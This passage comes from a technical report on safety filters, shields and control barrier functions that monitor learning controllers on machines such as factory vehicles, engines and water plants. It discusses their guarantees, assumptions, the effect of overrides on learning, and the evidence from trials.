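risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of each, and R(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from there. The user sets a threshold, and the shield blocks actions above it. One of their code examples accepts a risk of 5 per cent over 15 steps. In a state where every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones. Users who want a worst-case guarantee can have an adversary choose the outcomes instead of chance.

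Pranger and Könighofer write that shielding has seen few applications in reinforcement learning despite its well-developed theory. They blame poor software support and the expertise it takes to build the model. Their software addresses the first problem. It also generates the model automatically for a set of small grid worlds, but somebody would still have to write the model for a factory floor.

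### Control barrier functions

A shield of this kind needs a finite list of states, whereas speed and distance vary continuously. Control engineers often describe a continuous safe set with a function h(x) that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. For the vehicle, ignoring the reaction time, a suitable choice is

h = d − v²/(2a),

where d is now the measured distance to the obstacle. This is the room that would be left after an emergency stop.

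The filter does not wait for h to reach zero. It limits how fast h may shrink. For a machine whose motion follows f(x) + B(x)u under a command u, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual condition:

∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If there is always a permitted command that satisfies this condition, h is a control barrier function. The filter then applies the command closest to the policy's own, by minimising ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the condition. The margin h can shrink no faster than in proportion to its size, so h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt) and never falls below zero.

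On the vehicle, u is the acceleration, and the rate of change of h works out as −v(1 + u/a). Full braking (u = −a) makes this zero, so inside the safe set a permitted command always exists. While the vehicle is moving, the condition simplifies to

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

A vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second with good brakes and 2 metres clear ahead has an h of 1.25 metres. With α = 1 per second, it must already slow down gently, at 0.25 metres per second squared. With α = 2 per second, it may still accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. Both settings are safe according to the model, and both require full braking when h reaches zero. A smaller α makes interventions earlier and smoother but leaves the policy less freedom.

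If an engineer instead uses the plain distance, h = d, the rate of change of h is −v. This does not contain the acceleration, so the condition cannot determine when the filter should brake. A plain distance threshold has the same flaw. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes that, in general, the basic method works only if the command acts directly on the rate of change of h, and that other cases need an extended version.

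*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to a similar vehicle, a car with adaptive cruise control, and accounts for the limited strength of its actuators. A barrier that requires more braking than the brakes can supply does not guarantee safety. The method rests on older theory, which *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) traces to Nagumo's theorem. In essence, the theorem requires that h not decrease at the edge of the set.

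Disturbances weaken the result. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, only a relaxed version of the original set stays invariant. The vehicle may therefore come somewhat closer to the person than planned, so the engineer should draw the edge further away to compensate.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for industrial use that converts an invariant set engineers have already computed into a barrier function h, so they don't have to design h themselves. It also lets them adjust how early the filter intervenes, which older set-based filters mostly don't allow. The filter guarantees that the machine stays within its limits if disturbances are bounded. The paper also offers a faster, learned approximation for machines with little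 computing time, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

### Predictive safety filters

A third construction avoids computing the whole safe set in advance. At every step, the filter looks for a complete escape plan that begins with the policy's command. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set this up as an optimisation problem. The filter chooses N commands u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) so as to

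minimise ‖u_policy − u₀‖,

subject to these conditions:

- the predicted states follow the model, x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i), starting from the present state
- every predicted state and every command stays within its limits
- the last state, x_N, lies in a terminal set where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

For the vehicle, the terminal set is standstill. Suppose a pallet is 1.2 metres ahead, and the policy commands the vehicle to hold 1.5 metres per second for another tenth of a second. The vehicle would travel 0.15 metres in that time, leaving 1.05 metres, which is exactly its stopping distance with good brakes. An escape plan exists, so the filter passes the command. A tenth of a second later, the policy repeats the command. No escape plan can begin with it now, because it would leave too little distance to stop, so the vehicle brakes.

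If the filter finds no new plan of full length, it can follow the rest of its previous plan, which is still valid and leads to the terminal set. The induction therefore works as before, with the stored plan supplying the safe action.

The model will never match the machine exactly, so the filter tightens the limits for later steps of the plan. At step i it uses only a fraction 1 − ε_i of each limit, with

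ε_i = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ).

Here ε sets the size of the margin, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback corrects an error. In a simulated pendulum experiment, Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and a 20-step plan. The margin therefore grows from 2 per cent at the first predicted step to about 38 per cent at the last.

The main theorem concerns this tightened version. For any chosen ε, there is some size of model error that the filter can tolerate. If the real error stays below that size with probability p, and a plan exists at the start, the machine stays within all its limits at all times with probability at least p. In the experiment, a learning program with the filter swung the pendulum upright after 8 attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, without exceeding the permitted angle. The same program without the filter broke the limits. The trial was small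 and entirely simulated, but the task was hard because the pendulum had to reach 180 degrees without passing 185.

Some filters check one fixed manoeuvre instead of searching for a plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines the recoverable set for this case as all states from which the backup manoeuvre keeps the system within the limits and brings it to a terminal set after a given time. The vehicle's stopping formula describes such a set, with braking as the manoeuvre. This set can be smaller than the largest possible invariant set, since swerving might save a vehicle that can no longer brake in time. Most engineers would probably accept the smaller set for a vehicle with a tonne of goods on its fork.

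### Small risks over a long run

A worst-case guarantee covers every disturbance within the assumed range, and it holds however long the machine runs, because no step can take the machine out of the safe set. A probabilistic guarantee allows some chance of harm, so how much safety it provides depends heavily on whether that chance applies to a single step or to the whole run.

If each step carries an independent risk p, the probability of at least one bad outcome in N steps is

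1 − (1 − p)^N.

The vehicle decides ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. A risk of one in a million per decision sounds tiny, but it adds up to 3.5 per cent in an hour, 25 per cent in an eight-hour shift and 76 per cent in a five-day week. To bring the risk down to one in a million per hour, each decision would have to carry less than about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. (Where the steps are not independent, N times p is still an upper bound on the total.)

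Per-step thresholds in shields have this problem. The risk formula above assumes that the machine behaves as safely as it can after the action being judged, but its policy may take another action just below the threshold at the next step, and another after that. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields which judge each action separately do not bound the total risk. In one of its examples, an agent can take a 10 per cent risk up to three times, for a total risk of 27.1 per cent.

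One remedy is to give the policy a total allowance for risk and deduct what it uses, but this is difficult. Suppose traffic sends the vehicle into the left or the right aisle with equal odds, and each aisle offers a reckless move that always ends in a collision. The engineers accept a total risk of 50 per cent, which is unrealistically high, but the argument works for any value between 0 and 1. A policy that is reckless in only one aisle, whichever it is, meets the target, while a policy that is reckless in both always crashes. When the vehicle is in the left aisle and the policy proposes the reckless move, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right aisle.

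From this, Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee such a total and leave every acceptable policy unchanged, although the classical shield does both for zero risk. Their pessimistic shield guarantees the total by assuming the worst about all the paths not taken, but in their tests it permitted no more than a classical shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the best about those paths and interferes much less, but it cannot guarantee the total.

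### Robust shielding when the probabilities are uncertain

All these calculations also require probabilities, and nobody knows exactly how often a wheel slips or a person steps out from behind a rack. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample what happens after each action, calculate an interval for each probability, and assume the worst values within those intervals.

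Their shield keeps a violation budget, the maximum allowed probability of breaking the safety rule during the rest of the run. The budget starts at a chosen value p. Before each step, the policy must output both an action and a division of the remaining budget among the possible next states. The shield permits this proposal only if the average of the new budgets, under the adversary's worst probabilities, is no higher than the current budget. With a budget of 1 per cent and even odds of turning left or right, the policy could assign 2 per cent to the left aisle and nothing to the right. This division seems to supply the information that was missing in the two-aisle example.

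The theorem guarantees that every policy the shield permits has a probability of at most p of breaking the rule over the whole run, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. This holds both during and after learning. For the real machine, the guarantee holds only with a certain level of confidence, because unrepresentative samples may produce intervals that don't contain the true probabilities. If p is 1 per cent and the confidence level is 95 per cent, the overall chance of a violation could be as high as 6 per cent. The theorem also requires a finite model of everything that matters for safety.

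Rare events are especially difficult for this method. If an action has led to no collisions in 20,000 samples, the upper limit of a single 95 per cent confidence interval for the collision probability is still about 1 in 5,400. More samples reduce this limit but never bring it to zero. To rule out an outcome, the engineers must either know beforehand which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for every outcome that can occur.

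Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the robust shield in three families of small simulated environments, one of them based on Pac-Man. It met its safety targets, whereas a shield built on single best estimates often missed them when samples were few. With very few samples, the robust shield sometimes could not be built because the intervals were too wide for any policy to pass. Each safety figure came from only 15 episodes per evaluation, averaged over three training runs, so the experiments provide little evidence about very small risks.

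The samples also came from a simulator. Intervals obtained in this way bound the simulator's probabilities, and they apply to a factory only as far as the simulator matches it. Samples from the real vehicle would avoid this difficulty, but they would describe the vehicle at the time of sampling, perhaps with newer brakes. (Updating a shield as new data arrive is a separate problem.)

### What every proof assumes

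Worst-case proofs avoid adding up small risks only while their assumptions hold, and an assumption can fail with some probability per hour. If the brakes drop below the assumed deceleration once in ten million hours, the guarantee can be no stronger than that, however good the mathematics is. All these methods share six assumptions. For the vehicle with good brakes and a standing obstacle, the table shows how large an error in each assumption would use up the entire 15-centimetre margin.

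| Assumption | For the vehicle | Error that uses up the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Valid model | Total mass is as specified | 20% more mass |
| Bounded disturbances | The floor is level | A downhill slope of 2.5% |
| Correct sensing | The scanner measures the true distance | A reading 15 cm too long |
| Known delay | Braking starts within 0.2 s | Another 0.1 s |
| Working actuators | The brakes deliver their full force | One-sixth less force |
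| Reachable safe state | The vehicle can stop, and is harmless once it has | No single figure |

These errors are all ordinary, and several can occur together. A slightly overloaded vehicle on a slight slope would already be unsafe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail, because it may suddenly find no valid plan. They add a second optimisation problem, which always has a solution, to steer the machine back towards states where the filter works. This helps a machine that has strayed slightly outside its safe set, but recovery comes too late if the margin was all that separated the vehicle from a person.

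Sensing needs particular care because every method starts from the measured state. If the scanner misses a person, the monitor checks safety as if that person were not there. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) deals with sensors that become unreliable during operation. A separate detector raises an alarm, and the machine switches to a fallback that uses only the measurements it can still trust. The filter also restricts normal operation so that this fallback is always possible. For the vehicle, that might mean driving slowly enough to stop safely using only its wheel sensors and brakes. The approach works only if the detector notices the fault.

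The fallback must also end in a safe state. In the same paper, a flying machine is safe once its altitude and speed are zero, so it has to stay within reach of a place to land. For the transport vehicle, the engineers have to check that it can stand still safely everywhere the learned routes may lead, including on ramps, in front of emergency exits and where the stopped vehicle could pin somebody against a rack.

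## What happens when a controller learns under a monitor?

A monitor considerably affects what the policy learns, though the monitor's guarantee does not depend on that learning. The learning program receives results only for actions that the monitor passed or substituted, and it adjusts the policy to fit those results. The policy may learn to stay within the limits by itself or may keep proposing actions outside them, depending on how the monitor corrects an action and how the engineers record the correction.

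### Masking, projection and replacement

Suppose the transport vehicle is in a narrow aisle. Its policy can normally steer up to 30 degrees to either side, but here the monitor accepts at most 10. The policy's network favours 24 degrees to the right. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by how they handle an action the monitor would reject.

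Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the policy picks from a list, the program scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions. For example, a policy that would go left, straight or right with probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 per cent goes left with 40 per cent and straight with 60 per cent once the right turn is removed. For continuous commands such as a steering angle, Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the policy's whole range to fit the permitted one. The 24-degree command, four-fifths of the way to the normal limit, then becomes 8 degrees, four-fifths of the way to the permitted limit.

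Projection lets the policy choose any action, then replaces a forbidden choice with the nearest permitted one, which is 10 degrees in this example. Clipping a speed command is a simple form of projection, and control barrier functions and predictive filters usually work this way too.

With replacement, the monitor discards the 24 degrees and either applies a fallback such as braking or picks one of the permitted actions at random.

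These methods can keep the vehicle equally safe, but they give the learning program different experience. Projection changes every steering command that is too sharp to exactly 10 degrees, so the vehicle tries 10 degrees far more often than 6 and collects much of its experience at the limit of what is allowed. A braking fallback similarly produces a great deal of experience of braking. Random replacement spreads the experience evenly over the permitted actions, but it also makes the vehicle carry out many movements that the policy had no reason to choose. Masking leaves the pattern of exploration largely unchanged.

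Masking is harder to build, however. The monitor has to work out a reasonably complete set of safe actions at every step, in time for the policy to use it. If it can confirm only one or two, the policy has almost nothing to choose between and cannot learn properly. Projection needs some measure of distance, and there is no obvious "nearest" alternative to taking aisle 7. For a fallback, the monitor only has to check one proposed action and have one safe action ready, which may be all there is time for. (A mask also works only if the policy's software obeys it, so an independent monitor would still have to check the chosen action.)

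Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small four-rotor aircraft, with five learning algorithms. All the methods kept the machine safe. Replacement, the simplest method, performed best on average. Two small tasks are weak evidence for a general ranking, but the results suggest that a designer with a simple braking fallback may not need to build anything more complex.

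### Which action gets the credit?

After each step, the learning program stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, and it uses these records to adjust the policy. If the monitor changed the action, the engineers must decide whether to record the action the controller proposed or the one the monitor substituted.

Suppose the vehicle can take a bend fast or slowly. A slow turn earns 4 points. A fast turn would tip the load and lose 20 points, so the monitor replaces every fast command with a slow one. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording an override. The table applies them to this bend, with a penalty of 2 points per override for the methods that include one.

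| What the program records after an override | Learned value of "fast" | Learned value of "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, plain reward | 4 | 4 |
| Proposed action, reward minus penalty | 2 | 4 |
| Executed action, plain reward | never updated | 4 |
| Proposed action with penalty, and executed action without | 2 | 4 |

The true values are −20 and 4. With the first kind of record, the program assigns the fast turn the points that the slow turn earned, so it rates the two equally. This rating is accurate while the monitor works, because either command then produces a slow turn, but it is badly wrong about the vehicle itself. The error matters if the monitor fails or if somebody copies the policy to a vehicle with a different monitor.

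Crediting only the executed action avoids the false entry, but then the program learns nothing about the fast turn. The turn's estimated value stays at the network's initial estimate or one carried over from similar places. If fast turns earn 5 points on wider bends, the network may well estimate 5 here too, and the policy will keep commanding a turn that the monitor overrides every time.

A penalty puts the two values in the right order, but the policy still doesn't learn that the load would tip, because the load never tips. It learns where the monitor intervenes, which is a useful substitute for learning what is dangerous only if the monitor's limits are right.

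Which action to record also depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms assume that the current policy chose every recorded action, so recording a monitor's substitute action violates that assumption. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions chosen by anything, including a monitor, and Krasowski and colleagues expect recording the executed action to suit them better. Masking avoids the problem by removing actions from the list before the policy chooses, so the machine carries out whatever the policy proposes. Pranger and Könighofer make the trade-off explicit in their shielding software: correcting actions afterwards works with any learning algorithm but can bias what it learns, while masking requires an algorithm that accepts a mask.

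### A policy that leans on its monitor

Now suppose that a fast turn is harmless when the bend is empty, and earns 5 points. The monitor overrides it only when a person is near, which happens in a fraction q of all turns. Without a penalty, commanding "fast" earns on average

5(1 − q) + 4q = 5 − q,

which is never less than the 4 points for commanding "slow". The best policy is therefore to command a fast turn at every bend and let the monitor slow the vehicle down for people. Even if the policy's own sensors could detect the person, the reward gives it no reason to respond to them.

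This is a poor habit for the vehicle to acquire, because the monitor was meant as a backstop and has become the ordinary way of slowing down. Mattiuzzo and colleagues required that a learned strategy not trigger the safety functions more often than the risk assessment assumed, and a policy trained in this way could easily break that condition. (How frequent demands affect the accident rate is a matter for the next section.)

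With a penalty of p points per override, commanding "fast" earns 5 − q(1 + p) on average, so it beats "slow" only when q is below 1/(1 + p). A penalty of 1 point makes the policy slow down by itself wherever a person is near in more than half of all turns. The threshold falls to one turn in ten with a penalty of 9 points, and to one in a hundred with 99 points. With the 99-point penalty, the vehicle goes slowly even round a bend that is empty 98 per cent of the time. If the policy had sensors that could distinguish an empty bend from an occupied one, it could avoid this loss by slowing down only for people.

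Penalizing actions outside the monitor's provably safe set also trains the policy to avoid some safe actions, because that set is normally smaller than the set of actions that really are safe. One compromise is to make the penalty grow with the distance between the proposed and the permitted action, so that a command slightly over the limit receives only a small penalty.

Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty for each intervention improved performance during training. This supports using a penalty, although their experiments do not show how large it should be on a factory floor. Masking actions instead prevents overrides, but the policy then never learns to avoid the masked actions, so it depends completely on the mask.

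### When the monitor blocks all progress

A monitor can also accidentally stop the vehicle indefinitely. If a pallet sticks out into the detection field and the rules forbid reversing in that aisle, the monitor will reject every command until somebody moves the pallet. Computer scientists distinguish safety, meaning that something bad never happens, from liveness, meaning that something good eventually does, and a monitor designed only for safety can prevent liveness.

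A subtler deadlock occurs when the monitor's assumptions are false. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. One rule requires the pump to run after the water rises too high, and another requires it to stay off after methane is detected, because running it could cause an explosion. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If both occur, either running the pump or leaving it off breaks a rule, and the shield has no defined behaviour.

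Specification repair tries to get the machine out of such a situation by rewriting the rules while it operates. It requires rules in a restricted logical language, called GR(1), from which a computer can build a shield fairly quickly. The procedure has four steps:

1. A checker compares events with the shield's assumptions and pauses the learned controller when one of them fails.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what has just happened.
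3. A second program tests whether any shield could still enforce all the original requirements under the weaker assumptions. If so, it builds that shield.
4. If not, the first program weakens the requirements as well, guided by an example of how the environment could defeat them, and the second builds a shield for the new set.

In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. To ensure that the water eventually goes down, the specification must also assume that methane-free periods long enough for pumping will keep recurring, because methane could otherwise remain forever.

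Georgescu and colleagues trained policies for 200,000 simulated steps under the original assumptions, then evaluated them in a mine where high water and methane could occur together. The table gives averages over 10 training runs for the learned policies. The reward is negative, so values closer to zero are better. "Compliance" means satisfying the repaired rules.

| Controller | Compliance in training | Compliance in evaluation | Reward in evaluation | Actions overridden in evaluation |
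|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program from the original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 | – |
| Fixed program from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 | – |
| Learned policy, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 | – |
| Learned policy, fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Learned policy, self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 | 19% |

The fixed shield in this comparison failed because it let actions through when it reached a deadlock. The self-repairing shield complied with the constraints throughout and lost little reward by comparison. Two other methods train a policy to respect constraints but do not override its actions. Their policies complied in training but almost never in evaluation.

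The team repeated the experiment with the submarine game Seaquest, in which oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the shield assumed. Without repair, the shield failed in every evaluation. The repaired shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen every time and dropped only the requirement to reach certain depths. But the policy played much worse, with an average score of 59, against 225 in training.

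These results show that repair can restore progress when the logical language can express the failure. The proof guarantees that the repaired rules are consistent with what happened and that some shield can enforce them. It doesn't guarantee that the rules are acceptable, because weakening a requirement permits something that it used to forbid. In the mine, the program gave up flood protection whenever methane is present. That is probably the right choice, but it trades one danger against another, and a safety engineer would want to make it in person. The rewritten rules are readable, so someone could approve them while the machine waits. Georgescu and colleagues mention that repeated repairs could become slow for large specifications.

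### Learning in simulated grid worlds and a production cell

In the mine, the shield's model of its environment was wrong. Pranger and Könighofer tested the more favourable case in MiniGridSafe (June 2026), a set of simulated grid worlds. The software generates each world and the shield's model of it from the same description, so the model is correct by construction.

In the first world, a policy must steer a simulated vehicle across slippery, tilted tiles beside lava. With a probability of 0.1, the vehicle slides north or south, depending on the tilt. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and falling into the lava loses 1. Pranger and Könighofer trained policies with a mask that blocked any action with a risk above 0.01 of ending in lava, with a stricter mask set at 0.001, and with no mask, and averaged five runs of each. With either mask, the policies earned high rewards early in training and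 fell only a few times. Without a mask, they eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The paper plots these results as learning curves and gives no totals in the text.

The masks could be expected to allow some falls, since both thresholds are above zero. The unshielded result depends partly on the reward, because a route that ends in lava once in 20 runs still earns 0.9 points on average. The reward similarly influenced the choice of the short cut past the packing tables.

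The second world contains an opponent on patrol. The shield was designed for an opponent that always makes the worst possible move, and it allowed no risk. The shielded policies quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent. The unshielded ones never learned to avoid it well, and their reward stayed low. The shield apparently helped the policy learn its task here, because the policy no longer had to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture.

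That benefit disappears if a mask rules out too much. In *Production Cell Operation Optimization by Reinforcement Learning*, Pálvölgyi, Viharos and colleagues (2026) simulated a cell in a car factory where two handling units carry parts between machines. Their policy chose among 21 actions. One mask encoded the factory's existing production rules, another excluded only physically impossible actions, and a third combined the two. A learning algorithm that uses masks outperformed the other algorithms they tried. They also cite earlier work in which masks that enforced mediocre rules of thumb limited exploration and made the final policy worse. In their literature review, they found that tests in real factories are still rare.

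### An engine that learns on the test bench

The most detailed physical trial comes from RWTH Aachen University. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) let a policy learn from scratch on a real single-cylinder engine. The engine uses a form of compression ignition that is efficient and clean. Each combustion cycle affects the next, which makes the engine hard to control, and one bad command can cause severe damage.

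Before every cycle, the policy set the valve timing and the amounts of petrol and ethanol. Its reward covered the requested engine load, steady combustion, efficiency and two safety terms. The monitor was meant to prevent misfires and keep cylinder pressure from rising faster than 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation.

The policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that cannot guarantee that a computation will finish on time. The monitor ran on a separate real-time controller and determined the final command in each cycle. It used the fallback when the policy's output arrived too late, which happened in fewer than one in a thousand cycles.

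Nobody knew beforehand which commands were safe, so a measuring program first explored the engine for 68,000 cycles, about an hour and a half at 1,500 revolutions per minute. It moved outwards from a safe starting point until the engine exceeded the pressure limit or misfired, and it averaged the positions of these violations into a boundary. During learning, the monitor pulled any command outside the boundary back along a straight line towards the starting point. This resembles projection, though the result need not be the nearest permitted command. The program recorded the command the policy had proposed, with a penalty that grew with the command's distance from the boundary.

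For one common class of cycles, the monitor overrode 88.5 per cent of commands early in training, 53.2 per cent after 12,500 cycles and 12.9 per cent after 27,000. So the penalty made commands outside the boundary much less frequent but did not eliminate them. The policy stopped improving after about 50,000 cycles, or 1.1 hours of running, which took about two hours with pauses for computation and some faults.

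Bedei and colleagues then compared it with an earlier neural controller, which they had built from the measured data without trial-and-error learning.

| In a validation run | Learned policy | Earlier controller |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in engine load | 0.137 bar | 0.107 bar |
| Cycles above the pressure limit | 19 | 330 |
| Average excess in those cycles | 0.61 bar | 1.18 bar |
| Thermal efficiency | 30.2% | 28.8% |

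The learned policy followed the requested load slightly less well, but it was more efficient and much gentler on the engine. The difference in violations is less impressive than it looks because the earlier controller could not take the pressure limit into account. A conventional controller designed around that limit would have been a harder test.

The 19 violations also show that this monitor differs from one with a worst-case proof. Its boundary is a statistical estimate, which the team deliberately widened slightly so the policy could explore small excesses and learn from them. That is sensible for an engine, where a small excess causes a bit of wear. Neither widening the boundary nor finding it by crossing it repeatedly could serve as a model for protecting people.

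In a second experiment, the engine had to get half its energy from ethanol. The policy therefore had to move into a region that the measuring program had not explored. The monitor had no boundary there, so the team switched it off, reduced the random exploration and let the policy change slowly. Over 120,000 further cycles, about 2.7 hours of running, the policy came close to the ethanol target. Violations of the pressure limit in the validation runs fell from 159 at the start to 64 halfway and 4 at the end. The error in engine load rose from 0.139 to 0.237 bar. (It is not clear why the starting policy, taken from the first experiment, now had 159 violations instead of 19. The missing monitor may have contributed, or the validation run may have been more demanding.)

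Bedei and colleagues take this as evidence that a policy trained under a monitor can later adapt without one. The result is encouraging for use on test benches. But the monitor was absent just when the policy was meeting unfamiliar conditions, which is when a learning vehicle on a factory floor would need it most.

The policy in this trial changed while the machine was running, but the trial was short and took place in a laboratory. Bedei and colleagues report no human interventions. They call applications to real engines exceedingly rare and cite two others. In one, the policy controlled a single command with a range so narrow that the team considered a monitor unnecessary. The other used a shield of the type developed by Alshiekh and colleagues.

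### Water, cooling, sea gates and robots

Industrial deployments run for longer, but the evidence about them is weaker. The best-known recent case is the drinking-water plant at Drayton Valley in Canada. The vendor RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports that its software adjusts the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt particles clump together, within "operator managed guardrails", and that chemical use fell by 13 per cent. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* lists the same 13 per cent among several gains that "are possible", along with 15 per cent less water wasted in cleaning the filters. The two accounts differ on whether the saving has been achieved.

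According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, the software does not learn directly from operators' actions when they take over by hand, although the historical data used to prepare it include their earlier decisions. The credit problem arises here too, with a person in place of the monitor. Ignoring the takeovers avoids false credit, but it also discards the most informative moments, when an operator acted on knowledge the software lacked, such as that demand was about to rise.

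*From Research to Reality* comes from Amii, a research institute whose fellows founded RL Core. It reports that the company's system is active in three water and wastewater plants and "learns, adapts, and optimizes" in real time. That could describe either a policy that changes in service or a fixed policy that reacts to changing water. For another customer, the utility EPCOR, RL Core claims 47 per cent less chemical use within a year in a scrubber, a device that cleans gases. All these figures come from parties with an interest in the product. Before treating them as findings, one would want a comparison with the old controller under similar conditions and a count of takeovers and limit violations.

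The published research on Drayton Valley is more modest. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, used two years of sensor records from a pilot filtration unit there. Their program predicted sensor readings such as membrane pressure but did not control the plant. They wanted to choose in advance how fast a program should learn once it is in service, because testing settings on a working plant is slow and risky. A model that replays similar moments from the records generally ranked the settings correctly, while two neural-network models did poorly. This is useful preparation for learning in operation, but it provides no evidence on overrides or safety because no controller was learning on the plant.

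Coblin and colleagues cite a 2022 building-cooling trial by Luo and colleagues as an example of engineers tuning a learning controller directly on commercial equipment. Such trials are possible partly because a cooling system that strays from its target for ten minutes normally hurts nobody.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026), a study of 14 gates between the sea and a fjord on the Danish west coast, rejects learning on the real gates because mistakes would have real consequences for the surroundings. Instead, a program learns in a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real water levels. Whenever a new weather forecast arrives, the program learns a new strategy to replace the current one. The strategy in use therefore changes during operation, but all the exploration happens in the simulation. A factory could do the same with its vehicles overnight if its simulation were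 good enough.

Physical trials with robots are scarce too, at least among methods meant to give hard guarantees. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 such works and marked only a handful as including physical experiments. Two of those involve robot arms, and both combine projection with a penalty for overrides. Nesti and colleagues' monitor worked well on a real rover, but the rover's policy was frozen, so the trial shows that the monitor could stop the machine but not what happens when the policy keeps learning.

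### What a short trial can show about rare accidents

Short trials measure frequent events quite well. If a monitor overrides 129 of 1,000 independent commands, the true override rate is probably between 11 and 15 per cent. The same trial can show how fast the policy learns, how much it improves on the old controller and whether the monitor reacts in time.

Showing that accidents are rare takes a long time. If accidents occur at a constant rate and none happens in T hours, the rate could still be as high as about 3/T per hour, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Suppose ten vehicles run 16 hours a day for 30 days, a total of 4,800 hours, and nobody is hurt. The injury rate could still be as high as about one every 1,600 hours, or one every ten days for this fleet. To show a rate below one in a million hours, the same ten vehicles would have to run on the same schedule for about 51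 years without an injury.

The calculation is also too favorable to a machine that keeps learning, because it assumes that the rate stays the same while the policy changes. A larger fleet accumulates hours faster, but if each vehicle learns separately, those hours are spread across many different policies.

Engineers can learn more from a short trial by creating the situations that matter, as Nesti and colleagues did when they threw a box in front of their rover. A few hundred such tests, with obstacles at awkward heights and angles and the policy made to command full speed, would reveal far more about the monitor than an uneventful month on the factory floor. These tests work because the monitor, unlike the policy, does not change from day to day.

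## Which dangers can the monitor miss?

A monitor can pass every test and still leave people in danger, because the monitor and its tests cover only the dangers that engineers thought of and could measure. These gaps matter more when a machine keeps learning. A learning vehicle searches for new routes instead of staying on those its designer had in mind, so it is more likely than a conventional vehicle to end up in a situation that the monitor does not cover.

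### Hazards nobody listed

Suppose some of the vehicle's pallets carry solvent. The long route passes nothing that could ignite it, so the designer did not list fire as a hazard. The policy then finds a quicker route past a welding bay. The vehicle's speed, weight and distance to people all stay within their limits, so the monitor does not intervene.

Every component works in this example, and the program may contain no coding error. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe this as a new source of faults. Engineers used to attribute software failures to incorrect programming, but a program can now also learn a strategy that conflicts with its intended purpose.

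One remedy is a wider hazard analysis that covers every place the vehicle can reach, not just the routes people expect it to take. If that area is large, it takes less work to analyse part of it and use a position limit to keep the vehicle there. The welding bay then stays out of bounds until somebody has assessed it, so the vehicle can't use it as a short cut.

In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) suggest examining each step of the written safety argument for gaps in knowledge, then collecting field data on its assumptions. Data can be collected on an assumption such as "solvent never passes an ignition source" only if somebody has thought of it first. They also point out that no detailed example of such a safety argument exists yet for artificial intelligence in machinery.

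A position limit restricts where the vehicle can go without accounting for what it passes on the way. If the factory moves the welding bay into an approved aisle, the monitor will still let the vehicle drive there. The monitor may also miss hazards that nobody identified, because no analysis can prove that a list of hazards is complete.

### Harm in a quantity nobody measures

The monitor can also miss a hazard that is on the list. The vehicle's designer knows that a load can fall, but the monitor measures only the speed and total weight, not how the boxes are stacked. A tall, loosely wrapped pallet may drop a box in a bend that a low one takes safely, even though the monitor's readings are the same for both. The engineers can add a sensor for the height or tilt of the load. They can also set the speed limit for the least stable stack the factory allows, but this slows vehicles with safer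 loads too.

*AI-Driven Safety Systems* (Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) addresses hazards that manufacturers usually leave to warnings in the manual, such as tampered guards and tools left on moving parts after maintenance. A limit on speed or force would not reveal either. The prototype combines a lathe with a small robot arm. Cameras read markers on the guards and other parts, and antennas locate radio tags in the workers' clothing. A program with fixed rules compares this information with the state of the lathe. For example, if the lathe is running automatically with its door open, the program reports tampering. Depending on the rule, it can raise an alarm or stop the machines.

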